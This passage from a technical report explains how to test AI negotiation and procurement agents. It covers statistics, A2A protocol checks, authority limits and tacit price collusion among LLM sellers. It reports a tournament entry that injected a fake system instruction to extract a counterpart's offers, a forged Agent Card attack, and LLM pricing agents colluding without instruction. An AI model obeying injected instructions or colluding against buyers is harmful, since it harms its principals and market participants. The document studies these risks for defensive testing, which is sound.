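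The researchers think o3 pressured weaker sellers into these loss-making deals. As a buyer, o3 conceded less per round than any other model, but they did not test whether this caused the losses. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which never sold at a loss when a profitable deal was possible, did so in 0.7% of the cases where no profitable deal was possible. With 200 negotiations per pairing, GPT-4.1's true rate of selling at a loss to o3 could be anywhere from about 8% to 17%. The models are well behind current ones, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern.

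### How many runs

Suppose a company wants to test six buyers and six sellers, with either side opening, in five scenarios and with 300 runs of each combination. That makes

6 × 6 × 2 × 5 × 300 = 108,000 negotiations.

If each run takes three minutes and 50 run at once, the full set would take four and a half days. A seventh seller would add 18,000 runs, and a major update to one agent would mean repeating 18,000.

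If a combination fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 independent runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.99%, so 300 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often the combination will be used and how much damage each failure does. At that rate, a company that places 5,000 orders a year could still have about 50 failures a year.

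The 95% confidence applies to one combination, and this test has 360. If every combination had a true failure rate of 1%, about 18 would still show no failures in 300 runs. To claim with 95% confidence that all 360 have failure rates below 1%, the tester would need about 880 runs of each with no failures.

An interaction is harder to measure than a single failure rate because its contrast combines the uncertainty of four rates. With 300 runs per pairing, the tester would measure the 38-point contrast to within about 6 points. If B–Y failed 5% of the time instead of 40%, the contrast would be 3 points with a margin of error of nearly 4, so the tester could not tell it from zero.

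### Repeating one scenario

Running the standard docking-station order 300 times gives a tester little information about an order with two delivery addresses. Suppose the tester picks five scenarios at random from the company's orders, runs each 300 times and sees no failures. If some kinds of order always cause a failure and the rest never do, the 1,500 runs amount to only five observations. Those five show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 45% of orders cause failures (0.55⁵ ≈ 5%), whereas 1,500 independent observations would put the failure rate below 0.2%. A fault that affected 10% of orders would have a 59% chance of being absent from all five scenarios. The tester would need 29 scenarios to have a 95% chance of including it.

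Most cases are less extreme. Survey statisticians estimate the number of independent observations as

*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *N* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. Even if ρ is only 0.05, the 1,500 runs are worth about 94 independent ones.

Running 300 different orders once each is usually better than running one order 300 times. It costs the same, and if the orders are a random sample of what the company buys, 300 clean runs support the 1% limit for the whole mix. The bilateral-trade tournament did something similar with its 600 listings. One run per order cannot show how risky a particular order is, so the tester should repeat any order that fails, along with a few that would be especially costly to get wrong.

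### Running fewer negotiations

A company that cares only about its own buyer can skip the other five buyers, which cuts the 108,000 negotiations to 18,000. It can cut them further by running fewer negotiations with the suppliers it expects to use less. But the company then cannot tell whether a seller that does badly with its buyer would also do badly with the others. It would also learn little about an occasional supplier that becomes important when the usual one runs out of stock.

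Another way to reduce the number of runs is to use a covering array, a method from software testing. This is a list of test set-ups in which, for any two settings, every pair of values appears together at least once. Ten yes-or-no settings have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen set-ups cover every pair. In the company's test, the settings are the buyer, the seller, who opens and the scenario. Every buyer has to meet every seller, which takes at least 36 set-ups, and 36 are enough to cover all the other pairs too. With 300 runs each, that makes 10,800 negotiations, a tenth of the full test.

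But each pairing then appears in only one scenario, with only one side opening. If B and Y fail only when the seller opens and the order has two delivery addresses, the array has a one-in-ten chance of including that case. An array that covers every group of three settings needs 180 set-ups, or 54,000 negotiations, and would still have a 50% chance of missing it. Engineers developed covering arrays mainly for software that fails every time a bad combination occurs. Language models may fail only some of the time, so the tester still has to repeat each set-up.

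Adaptive sampling assigns more runs to the combinations that fail most often in a first round. The tester might run all 360 combinations 20 times, which takes 7,200 negotiations, then run the 15 worst another 300 times each, for 11,700 in total. A combination that fails 40% of the time is almost certain to fail at least once in the first round. One that fails 2% of the time has a 67% chance of completing all 20 runs without a failure, and the tester would then drop it. Adaptive sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare but very expensive failures.

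The first round can also overstate a pairing's failure rate. If 36 pairings each fail 5% of the time and the tester runs each one 20 times, there is a 94% chance that at least one will fail three or more times, a rate of 15% or higher, by luck alone. The tester should therefore estimate the failure rate only from the second round, and should fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the agents seem safer than they are.

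These methods work well together. A company could use a covering array for the first round, follow up failures with fresh runs, and set aside part of the budget to test the pairings it plans to use, whether or not they have failed.

### Tournaments between independent entrants

In most of the pairings above, one laboratory's model faced another's, and the same researchers wrote all the instructions. Tournaments include agents that many people designed separately.

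*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes an online competition held in February 2025 by a team led by MIT researchers. Participants from more than 40 countries entered, and the organisers ran over 180,000 negotiations in a round-robin. The final scenarios were the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). Entrants wrote only the prompts, and OpenAI provided access to the models. The competition therefore compared prompts, not agents with different models, harnesses and tools.

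Instructions alone made a large difference. Agents given warm instructions tended to do better than those given cold ones, including on the value they claimed for themselves. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry instructed to use ruthless tactics. Its counterparts often walked away, so it struggled to claim value. Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random, so warm prompts may also have been better written in other ways.

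Another entry, Inject+Voss, sent what looked like a system instruction asking the counterpart to list its opening, middle and final offers, and promised that the answer would stay hidden. It was among the best at claiming value, but counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 12% of entries. The trick's success may depend on the model as much as on the counterpart's prompt. Because entrants did not choose their own models, the competition cannot show how well the trick would work against another vendor's agent.

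The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) is an older example in which each team independently writes its own program. It has run since 2010, and *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) covers the sixteenth edition. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) explains that the programs meet in round-robins with a fixed protocol and deadline, and that each program's preferences are private. The organisers score both an agent's own gain and the two sides' combined gain. In the 2022 league, dozens of agents from around the world exchanged bids on contracts with several terms, according to *ChargingBoul* (2025), an account by one of the teams.

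ANAC's results also show why a ranking depends on who else takes part. In *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020), researchers entered a new agent in an ANAC-style tournament, then repeated the tournament without it to see how it had affected the others' scores. One opponent, a hardliner, reached agreement in 49.6% of its sessions and averaged 0.496 out of 1, because it got everything it wanted when the other side gave in and nothing otherwise. Against opponents that gave in more often, the same strategy would have scored much higher.

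All ANAC agents are open source, so a tester can download many years of independently designed opponents. But they send structured bids instead of free text, and most entries, including the winners, follow fixed rules, according to *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024). A tester can use them to see how a buyer responds to different patterns of concession, but not whether it can be talked into a bad deal. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) also notes that ANAC sessions are isolated two-party negotiations or small fixed groups, and that the number of rivals competing for the same deal does not vary.

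### Tracing a failure

After finding a bad pairing, the tester has to work out what went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, they blame the earliest.

Researchers collected logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and three experts identified the agent and step responsible for each of 184 failures. This took the experts 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the same job. The table averages the results over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

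| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half with the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for finding the step was barely better than guessing, and accuracy fell to almost zero on the longest logs (93 to 130 steps). Newer methods do better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in finding the agent and 50.0% in finding the step after filtering out irrelevant parts of the log. Results like these can help in deciding which part of a log to read first, but they are much too unreliable for settling which company should pay for a failure.

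The results may not carry over to negotiations. The agents in the 2025 study worked together on questions with a correct answer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that in practice there is often no such answer, and a negotiation has no single correct price. With only a buyer and a seller, a random guess would pick the right agent half the time, so 53.5% would be a poor score.

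Blaming only the earliest error can also overlook a later one. Suppose the seller writes $105 in its message but enters $115 in the price field, and the buyer accepts without asking. The seller erred first, but the buyer should have noticed the contradiction. Both errors were decisive, because correcting either would have prevented the failure. When the agents belong to different companies, the tester should report every decisive error so that each company can fix its own.

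Automated attribution is more reliable across many failures than on a single one. Zhang and colleagues found that all three methods correctly identified which agent caused the most failures in one system, though they made many mistakes on individual logs. A tester can use a language model to sort hundreds of failed negotiations by the agent responsible, then have people read the most serious ones.

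A tester who has saved the state after every message can find by experiment which message caused a failure. Suppose agents B and Y fail in 40% of negotiations. The tester takes one failed negotiation and runs it 50 more times from each saved point. If 42% of the continuations from message 4 fail, but 90% of those from message 5 do, message 5 probably caused the failure. With 50 continuations, the margin of error is up to 14 points, so the 2-point rise from the usual 40% could easily be chance, but the 48-point jump is too large for that. The tester then rewrites message 5 and runs the continuations again. If the failure rate drops to 6%, message 5 was decisive.

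After finding the message, the tester can determine whether the fault lies with one agent or with the pairing by applying the replacement diagnostic from that point in the negotiation, first with A in B's place and then with X in Y's. If the fault lies with the pairing, only tests of B with Y will show whether a fix has worked.

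## Checking that the agents understand each other and stay within their authority

After two agents settle on a fair price, their companies may still disagree about what the buyer ordered, or find that its agent had no authority to order it. Interoperability tests check for these failures. It helps to arrange the tests in layers, because a pair of agents can pass every test in the lower layers and still fail in the next one up.

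| Layer | Test | Failure that passes every lower layer |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Each agent finds the other, logs in and gets a reply, then does so again after the tester cuts the connection | (Lowest layer) The buyer's software gives up after 30 seconds, but the seller's agent needs ten minutes |
| Message format | Send every type of message the purchase needs, in each protocol version that either side supports | Messages arrive, but the seller's software reads them by the rules of an older version |
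| Task states | Take an order through every state, including a pause, a refusal and a cancellation | The seller's agent pauses to ask for an address, the buyer's software treats the pause as work in progress, and both wait |
| Meaning | Both agents restate the terms in full, and a program compares them | The buyer orders 18 bags and the seller prepares 18 crates |
| Identity | An impostor with a valid signature offers the same goods on the same terms | The agents agree on the terms, but the seller is not the approved supplier |
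| Authority | Lower the buyer's limit during the negotiation | The right companies agree on clear terms that the buyer's agent may no longer accept |
| Commitment | Send the same acceptance twice | Both agents have authority, but the seller books two orders |
| Records | Match every order in one company's system with the other's | The companies make one valid order, but their logs share no order number, so nobody can join them |

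The table lists the layers in the order a tester should check them for a fault. A real exchange does not go through them one at a time. Login, for example, happens at the start, but it only shows that the other side holds a valid password or key. The identity test checks which company holds it.

### How the A2A protocol works

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) mainly covers the first three layers. Google released it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. On 17 August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Axios also reported the move in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). By November the stable version was 1.0.1, and Rijo describes version 1.1 as a release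 candidate.

In the docking-station purchase, an exchange over A2A would run like this:

1. The buyer's software, the client, fetches the supplier's Agent Card from a fixed address on the supplier's website. The card lists the agent's skills, its network addresses, the protocol versions it supports and the ways to log in.
2. The buyer's agent sends a message. Each part of the message holds text, a file or structured data.
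3. The supplier's agent, which A2A calls the remote agent, answers directly or opens a task with its own identifier.
4. The task moves through a series of states until it ends.
5. The supplier's agent returns the result, such as a quotation.

| Task state | What it means for the purchase |
|---|---|
| Submitted, working | The supplier's agent has received the request or is dealing with it |
| Input required | It needs an answer, such as a delivery address |
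| Auth required | It needs a credential or someone's approval |
| Completed, failed, canceled, rejected | The task is over and accepts no more messages |

The buyer sees only what the remote agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools. A "completed" status is therefore the supplier's own report, and the buyer needs other evidence that the supplier has set aside 500 docking stations. A2A also has no state showing that both companies are bound by a contract, so they have to agree which message creates it.

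A2A labels each message as coming from the "user" or the "agent", and the buyer's agent, as the client, gets the "user" label. If the supplier's harness passes that label on to its model, the model could favour the buyer, because chat models tend to accommodate users. A tester can check this by having the supplier's agent open the connection instead.

Companies will probably run different versions of A2A for some time. Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0* that the project's JavaScript SDK reached version 1.0 four months after the specification did. Version 1.0 changed how messages identify their contents and renamed the task states, for example from "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". Clients declare their version in the A2A-Version header, and a server must treat a request without that header as version 0.3.

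If the buyer's software uses version 1.0 but omits the header, a supplier that supports only 1.0 returns an error, which somebody will notice. A supplier that supports both versions instead replies in the old format, and the buyer's software may wait for a state name that never arrives.

Two careful developers can also interpret the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* differently. In one published copy, one passage requires the operation that sends a message to return immediately, while another requires it, by default, to wait until the task ends or needs input. A buyer's developer following the first passage might set a 30-second limit, while a supplier's developer following the second might keep the connection open for ten minutes. The buyer's software would then time out and resend the order. The specification allows agents to detect repeated messages but does not require it, so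 the supplier could end up with two orders for 500 docking stations.

Support for A2A is broad, but it is hard to tell how much companies use it, because none of the figures below measures how many orders pass through it. The Agentic AI Foundation counts more than 150 supporting organisations, as did the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) four months earlier. Google, Microsoft and Amazon support it on their cloud platforms, and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant with other companies' apps. The Foundation also mentions production use in supply chains but names no company there. Rijo reports that only five of 22 AI firms use the protocol.

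### What the official test kits check

A2A has an official Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK). According to *a2a elixir*, the documentation for one implementation, the kit runs against a live server and checks that it follows the protocol, which makes it a conformance test in this report's terms. It can find faults that a developer's own tests miss. In January 2026, WildFly's *A2A Java SDK for Jakarta 1.0.0.Alpha1 is released* announced software that passed all the tests inherited from its parent project but not the TCK. The kit was changing at the time to support version 1.0, so some of those failures may not have been caused by WildFly's code.

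The kit tests servers, so a pass for the supplier's agent is no evidence about a buyer's agent that acts only as a client. A second tool, the Integration Test Kit, covers more of the connection between the two. According to ecosyste.ms' *a2a-itk* (2026), it checks whether different implementations and versions of A2A work together. Ghumare also recommends the A2A Inspector, a web page that shows an agent's raw messages beside a list of errors. An independent kit, ecosyste.ms' *a2a-compliance*, adds a security audit for companies that operate agents.

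A company should run these tools first, since they are quick and make later failures easier to interpret. But they check only the protocol, and A2A does not define what a purchase means. It describes a skill by a name, tags and examples, with no agreed vocabulary for them. In the Linux Foundation announcement, Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, calls A2A "the syntactic layer" and expects richer semantics to come later. The "common semantic model" that the same announcement attributes to A2A covers things like tasks and messages, but does not specify how much coffee is in a crate.

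### Bags in March or crates in July

Reid and colleagues give an example of a misunderstanding that such tools would miss. A buyer's agent sends a supplier's agent a record that lists the item as coffee, the quantity as 18 and the delivery date as 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier prepares 18 crates for 3 July. The record is valid, both agents process it correctly by their own rules, and neither reports an error.

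To turn this into a test, the tester gives the two agents different default units and date formats, then has them place the order. Before either agent can commit, each must restate the terms in full. If a bag holds one kilogram and a crate holds 12 bags, the restatements would be:

| | Buyer's agent | Supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 18 bags | 18 crates of 12 bags |
| Total weight | 18 kg | 216 kg |
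| Delivery | Saturday 7 March 2026 | Friday 3 July 2026 |

The pair passes if a program finds the difference and neither agent commits until they have resolved it. The tester also needs a control case in which both agents mean the same thing, because a pair that blocked every order would pass the first case.

Matching restatements can still hide a misunderstanding, for example if the supplier's agent simply repeats "18" and "03-07-2026". Each agent should write its restatement before it sees the other's, since a language model may otherwise copy its counterpart. The restatement should come from the order that the system at that agent's company is about to execute. Otherwise the supplier's model might correctly write "18 bags" while its order system books 18 crates.

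The choice of test dates also matters, because only 12 × 12 − 12 = 132 dates a year, or about 36%, can be confused between day-first and month-first formats. The date 25-03-2026 is unambiguous because there is no 25th month, and 07-07-2026 is the same in both formats. A tester who always used delivery dates after the 12th of the month would never find the fault.

Reid and colleagues recommend a shared vocabulary and a message format that the platform enforces, but warn that companies can still interpret a field such as "deadline" differently. For instance, both agents might restate the delivery date as 7 March, but the supplier means the day the goods leave its warehouse and the buyer means the day they arrive. To catch this, the test environment can simulate the delivery and check whether the goods arrive on the date in the buyer's system.

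### Who is behind the card

The buyer's agent reads the address for its orders from the supplier's Agent Card, so a forged card can redirect them. Ghumare describes an attack, reported by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which the forger copies a trusted card and changes only the network address. A2A lets a company sign its card with a private key. If anyone then alters the card, a check with the matching public key fails.

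Ghumare notes that the signature on a signed card protects the card's contents but does not establish who the signer is, although the Agentic AI Foundation describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". An impostor can create its own key, sign its own card and pass the signature check. The buyer therefore needs a list of its approved suppliers' keys from a separate source, such as the supply contract.

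A tester can offer the buyer's agent four cards: the supplier's real card, the same card with a changed address, an unsigned copy, and a lookalike that an impostor has signed with its own key. The agent passes if it sends an order only to the address on the real card. Another version of the test should hide instructions in the card's description, because the agent may feed that text to its model.

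### A limit that changes during the negotiation

In another example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, which takes several days, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller did nothing wrong, and the buyer's only practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

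The basic test repeats this with a scripted seller. The tester starts the negotiation with a $20,000 limit, lowers it to $10,000 after a few messages, then has the seller offer a deal at $14,000. The pair passes if the buyer's harness checks the limit again at the moment of commitment and blocks the acceptance. Some variations find faults that the basic test would miss:

| Case | What the tester does | Pass condition |
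|---|---|---|
| Unchanged limit | Leaves the limit at $20,000 | The agent is still able to accept $14,000 |
| Open offer | Lowers the limit after the buyer's agent has offered $14,000, then has the seller accept | The agent withdraws the offer before the seller accepts |
| Two purchases | Starts two $8,000 purchases under a total limit of $10,000 | Only one goes through |
| Missing limit | Turns off the access system | The agent makes no commitment |

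If the seller can form a contract by accepting the buyer's offer, checking the buyer's limit at acceptance is too late. The harness has to check the limit before it sends any binding offer and withdraw open offers when the limit falls. The seller may still accept an offer before the withdrawal arrives, though short expiry times make that less likely.

Two purchases can both pass a check if neither has yet reduced the remaining budget. The access system should therefore approve each purchase and reserve the money for it in a single step. That also prevents the limit from changing between the check and the commitment.

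The tester should watch what the agent does after the harness blocks a deal. The agent might tell the seller that its limit has dropped to $10,000, which would keep it within its authority but reveal its reservation price. The agent's reaction can vary, so testing it takes many more runs than the few needed to test the block, which works the same way every time.

A2A's "auth required" state can support these checks by letting an agent pause a task until somebody approves the next step. The state does not grant permission by itself, and Ghumare warns that an approval for one step does not cover later messages in the same task. A tester can check this by approving a purchase at $9,000, then having the seller raise the price to $9,500. Unless the approval explicitly covered a price range, the buyer's agent should ask for approval again, even though the new price is still within its limit.

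### Undoing a commitment

Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period, in which either principal can cancel before the deal takes effect. This would have helped the company with the server order, but it is much less suitable when a truck leaves in an hour.

A cooling-off period also needs a test, because the software can block a cancellation that the contract allows. Suppose the contract allows 24 hours for cancellation, but the supplier's agent marks the task "completed" as soon as the buyer accepts. Under A2A, a client cannot cancel a completed task, so the buyer's request returns an error. The companies can keep the task open until the 24 hours have passed, or create a separate message for cancelling an order. The test passes if a cancellation within the period removes the order from both companies' systems and releases the stock and the money.

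### Signed mandates

Payment protocols can record an agent's authority in a mandate, a statement signed by the principal of what the agent may buy and for how much. The seller or payment company checks the signature. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) works alongside A2A and authorises payments. According to the Linux Foundation, more than 60 organisations support AP2. The commerce protocol UCP can use AP2's mandates to record what the Foundation calls "strong cryptographic evidence of the user's consent to purchase".

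A signed mandate shows that the holder of a particular key signed that exact text, which helps if an agent invents an authorisation or somebody alters the amount. It does not show that the principal meant what it signed. In the server example, the manager authorised $20,000 by mistake, and a mandate for that amount would still have had a valid signature.

A signed mandate could even make the correction harder. A seller can check the signature without contacting the buyer, so the old mandate still appears valid after the manager lowers the limit. The company can make mandates expire quickly or publish a list of those it has withdrawn. A week-long mandate could leave the old limit usable for almost a week, whereas an agent with a 15-minute mandate usually has to get a new one, and so have its authority checked again, before it commits. A tester should withdraw a mandate during a negotiation,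 try to use it, and measure how long it continues to work.

Mandates can also leak private information. If the buyer's agent shows the supplier a signed document with a $120 ceiling, the supplier's agent has little reason to accept $105. The buyer can instead show the document only to the payment company, or sign only the final price. Reid and colleagues mention a third option, in which an agent proves a claim such as "sufficient funds" without revealing the balance.

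A spending limit enforced at the time of payment, as in the Mastercard pilot described earlier, may also come too late. The agent may already have agreed to buy, and blocking the payment would leave the company still owing money for the order.

### Matching the two companies' records

After each run, the tester should compare the orders in both companies' systems. A program can pair them by a shared identifier, then compare the product, quantity, price, delivery date and names of the parties. An order fails if these details differ or it exists in only one system. With A2A, the supplier's server creates the task identifier and returns it to the buyer, so both companies can log it. Ghumare notes that one request may pass through several other tools, each with its own logging, so both companies should attach the identifier at every step.

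For deployed agents, Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, in which each company signs the record of its own agents' actions. They point out that a signature commits the company to the record's accuracy but does not prove that the action happened. A supplier can sign a record saying it dispatched 500 docking stations when its warehouse is empty. Both coffee companies could also sign the same order for "18" on "03-07-2026" and still disagree about what it meant.

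Signed records can also be incomplete, because if the supplier never logs an awkward message, the signatures on its other records are still valid. The buyer's copy can reveal the gap, so each company should keep the signed messages it receives as well as those it sends. The tester checks this by removing one message from the supplier's log, changing one price in the buyer's, and giving both logs to someone who did not see the run. That person should be able to find both changes and tell which log contains each.

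Even perfect records do not settle who is right when the companies interpreted an order differently. Reid and colleagues suggest that the companies' agreement specify in advance whose interpretation applies.

### Letting a program handle the binding terms

A company can avoid many of these failures by giving the agents less to decide. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's actions and the format of its messages when it deals with unknown counterparts, although this makes the agent less useful for general work. A purchasing system can similarly use an arbiter, an ordinary program with fixed rules that handles every binding term. The agents can still discuss the order in free text, but nothing binds either company until the arbiter records a deal.

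For the docking stations, it could work as follows:

1. Each agent submits a form with the product code, quantity, unit price, currency, arrival date and address.
2. The arbiter rejects any value that is not in the agreed catalogue or format.
3. It asks each company's access system whether the deal is within the agent's current limits, and has the buyer's system reserve the money.
4. If the forms match and both systems approve, it records one order and sends both companies a copy. It ignores repeated submissions.

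| Failure | With the arbiter |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous unit or date | Gone, if the catalogue and form define both |
| Outdated limit | Gone, if the access system is up to date |
| Duplicate order | Gone for resent forms; an agent can still place a new order by mistake |
| Records that differ | Rare, but a company's own system can still import the order wrongly |
| Impostor | Remains, unless someone checks each company before it joins |
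| Overpayment within the limit | Remains |
| Deadlock or slow agreement | Remains |
| Leaked limits and false statements | Remain wherever the agents can use free text |
| Promise made only in the chat | Remains |

The last failure may become more common. If the form has no field for installation, the supplier's agent might promise free installation in the chat, and the buyer's agent might accept a higher price in return. The arbiter would record the price but not the promise. The contract can state that only the form is binding, but the buyer would then have paid for installation it cannot claim. A tester should search the conversations for promises that are missing from the form.

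The arbiter can also reveal one company's limit to the other. If the seller's agent could submit prices and see which ones exceeded the buyer's authority, it could find a whole-dollar limit between $100 and $227 in seven attempts, by halving the 128 possibilities each time. The arbiter should therefore check a company's limit only when that company's own agent submits a form, and report the reason for a refusal only to that company.

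Someone also has to run the arbiter, and whoever does can see the terms of every deal. An error in it would affect all the companies that use it. But a program with fixed rules is much easier to test than a language model. It should always give the same result for the same forms and limits, so the developer can test many combinations with one run each. The company can then spend most of its joint-test runs on the bargaining.

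The main drawback is less flexibility. A form for price, quantity and date cannot express "300 now and the other 200 when the new office opens" unless its designer planned for split deliveries, so a person would have to handle orders like that. For repeat purchases of standard goods such as docking stations, this seems a minor drawback compared with the benefit of removing the duplicate orders and outdated limits. A first contract for custom equipment has many more terms that matter, and an arbiter could safely handle only some of them.

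## Testing markets of many agents

In a test with one buyer and one seller, the tester fixes what other suppliers charge, how many other buyers want docking stations and how busy any shared system is. In a real market, other companies' agents affect all of these, which allows three kinds of failure that such a test cannot show: sellers' agents can settle on high prices without agreeing to do so, buyers' agents can all switch supplier at once, and agents can use up a resource they share. Reid and colleagues expect failures in open environments to appear across whole populations of agents. Environments such as Magentic Marketplace can already run hundreds of agents, so the main difficulty is knowing what to measure.

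### High prices without an agreement

Suppose three suppliers' agents sell docking stations and can see each other's list prices. If one agent cuts its price and the others match it the next day, the first agent gains almost nothing. All three may therefore keep their prices high without ever exchanging a message, which economists call tacit collusion. A buyer's agent that negotiated with any one of them would find an ordinary seller with a high asking price.

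Researchers measure the effect with the profit-gain index:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what the sellers earn when each charges its most profitable price given the others' prices. Monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set every price to maximise total profit. An index of 0 means the sellers earn the competitive profit, and 1 means they earn as much as a perfect cartel.

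Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a simulated market in which four sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make, and customers can also buy nothing. If all four charge a price *p*, each seller's share of the customers is *k* ÷ (4*k* + 1), where *k* = e^(4(2 − *p*)). At $1.60, *k* is about 4.95 and the share is 23.8%, so each seller earns 0.60 × 0.238 ≈ $0.143 per potential customer. Competitive profit in this market is $0.0815 and monopoly profit is $0.2011, so

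Δ = (0.143 − 0.0815) ÷ (0.2011 − 0.0815) ≈ 0.51.

The same calculation for other prices shows a weakness of the index. The last column applies the formula to prices instead of profits.

| Price all four charge | Profit per seller | Profit-gain index | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.14 | $0.035 | −0.39 | −0.26 |
| $1.33 (competitive) | $0.082 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.60 | $0.143 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| $2.05 (monopoly) | $0.201 | 1 | 1 |
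| $3.00 | $0.034 | −0.40 | 2.31 |

A price war at $1.14 and a badly overpriced market at $3.00 have almost the same profit-gain index, because at $3.00 most customers buy nothing. A tester needs both indices to tell them apart.

### Two sellers with the same model

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the best-known early pricing experiment with language models. Two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices at the same time for 300 periods. Each agent saw its unit cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. It also wrote itself notes for the next period. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them how demand worked or suggested that they avoid competing.

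Fish and colleagues told the agent to maximise long-run profit in both versions of the prompt. In the first, they added that it should not do anything to undermine profitability. In the second, they encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. They ran each version 21 times. With two sellers, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.92. Agents with the second prompt charged an average of $1.69 over the last 50 periods. Those with the first charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price.

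To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 restarts, the agents' next prices were $0.039 higher on average than in the original runs. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by nearly the same amount. The effects are small, but they show that the notes influenced the prices. Asking the model about its intentions would not have helped, because ChatGPT told the researchers that it would not lead a user into collusion.

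The result still held in February 2026, when Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4. The average price was $1.79. The average profit per seller was 27.19, compared with a competitive level of 22.29 and a monopoly level of 33.75, which gives an index of 4.90 ÷ 11.46 ≈ 0.43. The median run had an index of 0.60, so a few low-profit runs pulled the average down.

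### More sellers and different sellers

Two copies of one model are an easy case for collusion, since each can probably predict roughly how the other will react. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether collusion survives when sellers differ in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They ran each condition ten times, and their main agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

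Two agents instructed to value future profit settled at $1.80, or 22% above the competitive price. The average price fell to $1.62 when one agent valued only immediate profit, and to $1.58 when one could not see its rival's past prices. An agent paired with Q-learning, an older algorithm that learns prices by trial and error, never reached a stable price and stayed within 8% of the competitive level. But pairing the model with a smaller version of itself made little difference to the price.

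Keppo and colleagues also conclude that collusion fades as sellers join, but they measure every price against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price itself falls with each new seller, to $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Recalculating from their demand formula gives a less reassuring result:

| Sellers | Price reached | Reported rise | Rise over the correct competitive price | Profit-gain index |
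|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.36 |

The five-seller figures are rough because those markets never settled, so the price reported is the lowest one in the final period. Collusion still weakens beyond three sellers, but five sellers keep about a third of the possible gain. With three sellers, the price was exactly the monopoly price of $2.00, which may be a coincidence because $2.00 is a round number.

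In a smaller set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, differences between the sellers again lowered the price, from $2.31 to $2.00 or $2.09. All three prices were above the monopoly price of $1.92, so the market was still not competitive.

### Four vendors in one market

Lee's market comes closer to what a buyer might face, because its sellers used models from four vendors: Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. Lee tested 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. The table shows eight of the combinations.

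| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 |

Mixing vendors did not reliably protect buyers. The market with one of each looks good for them, but the highest price index came from a mix of Gemini and Claude. Across all runs, mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. The GPT market shows why the price index matters, since its profits were low because its agents charged too much.

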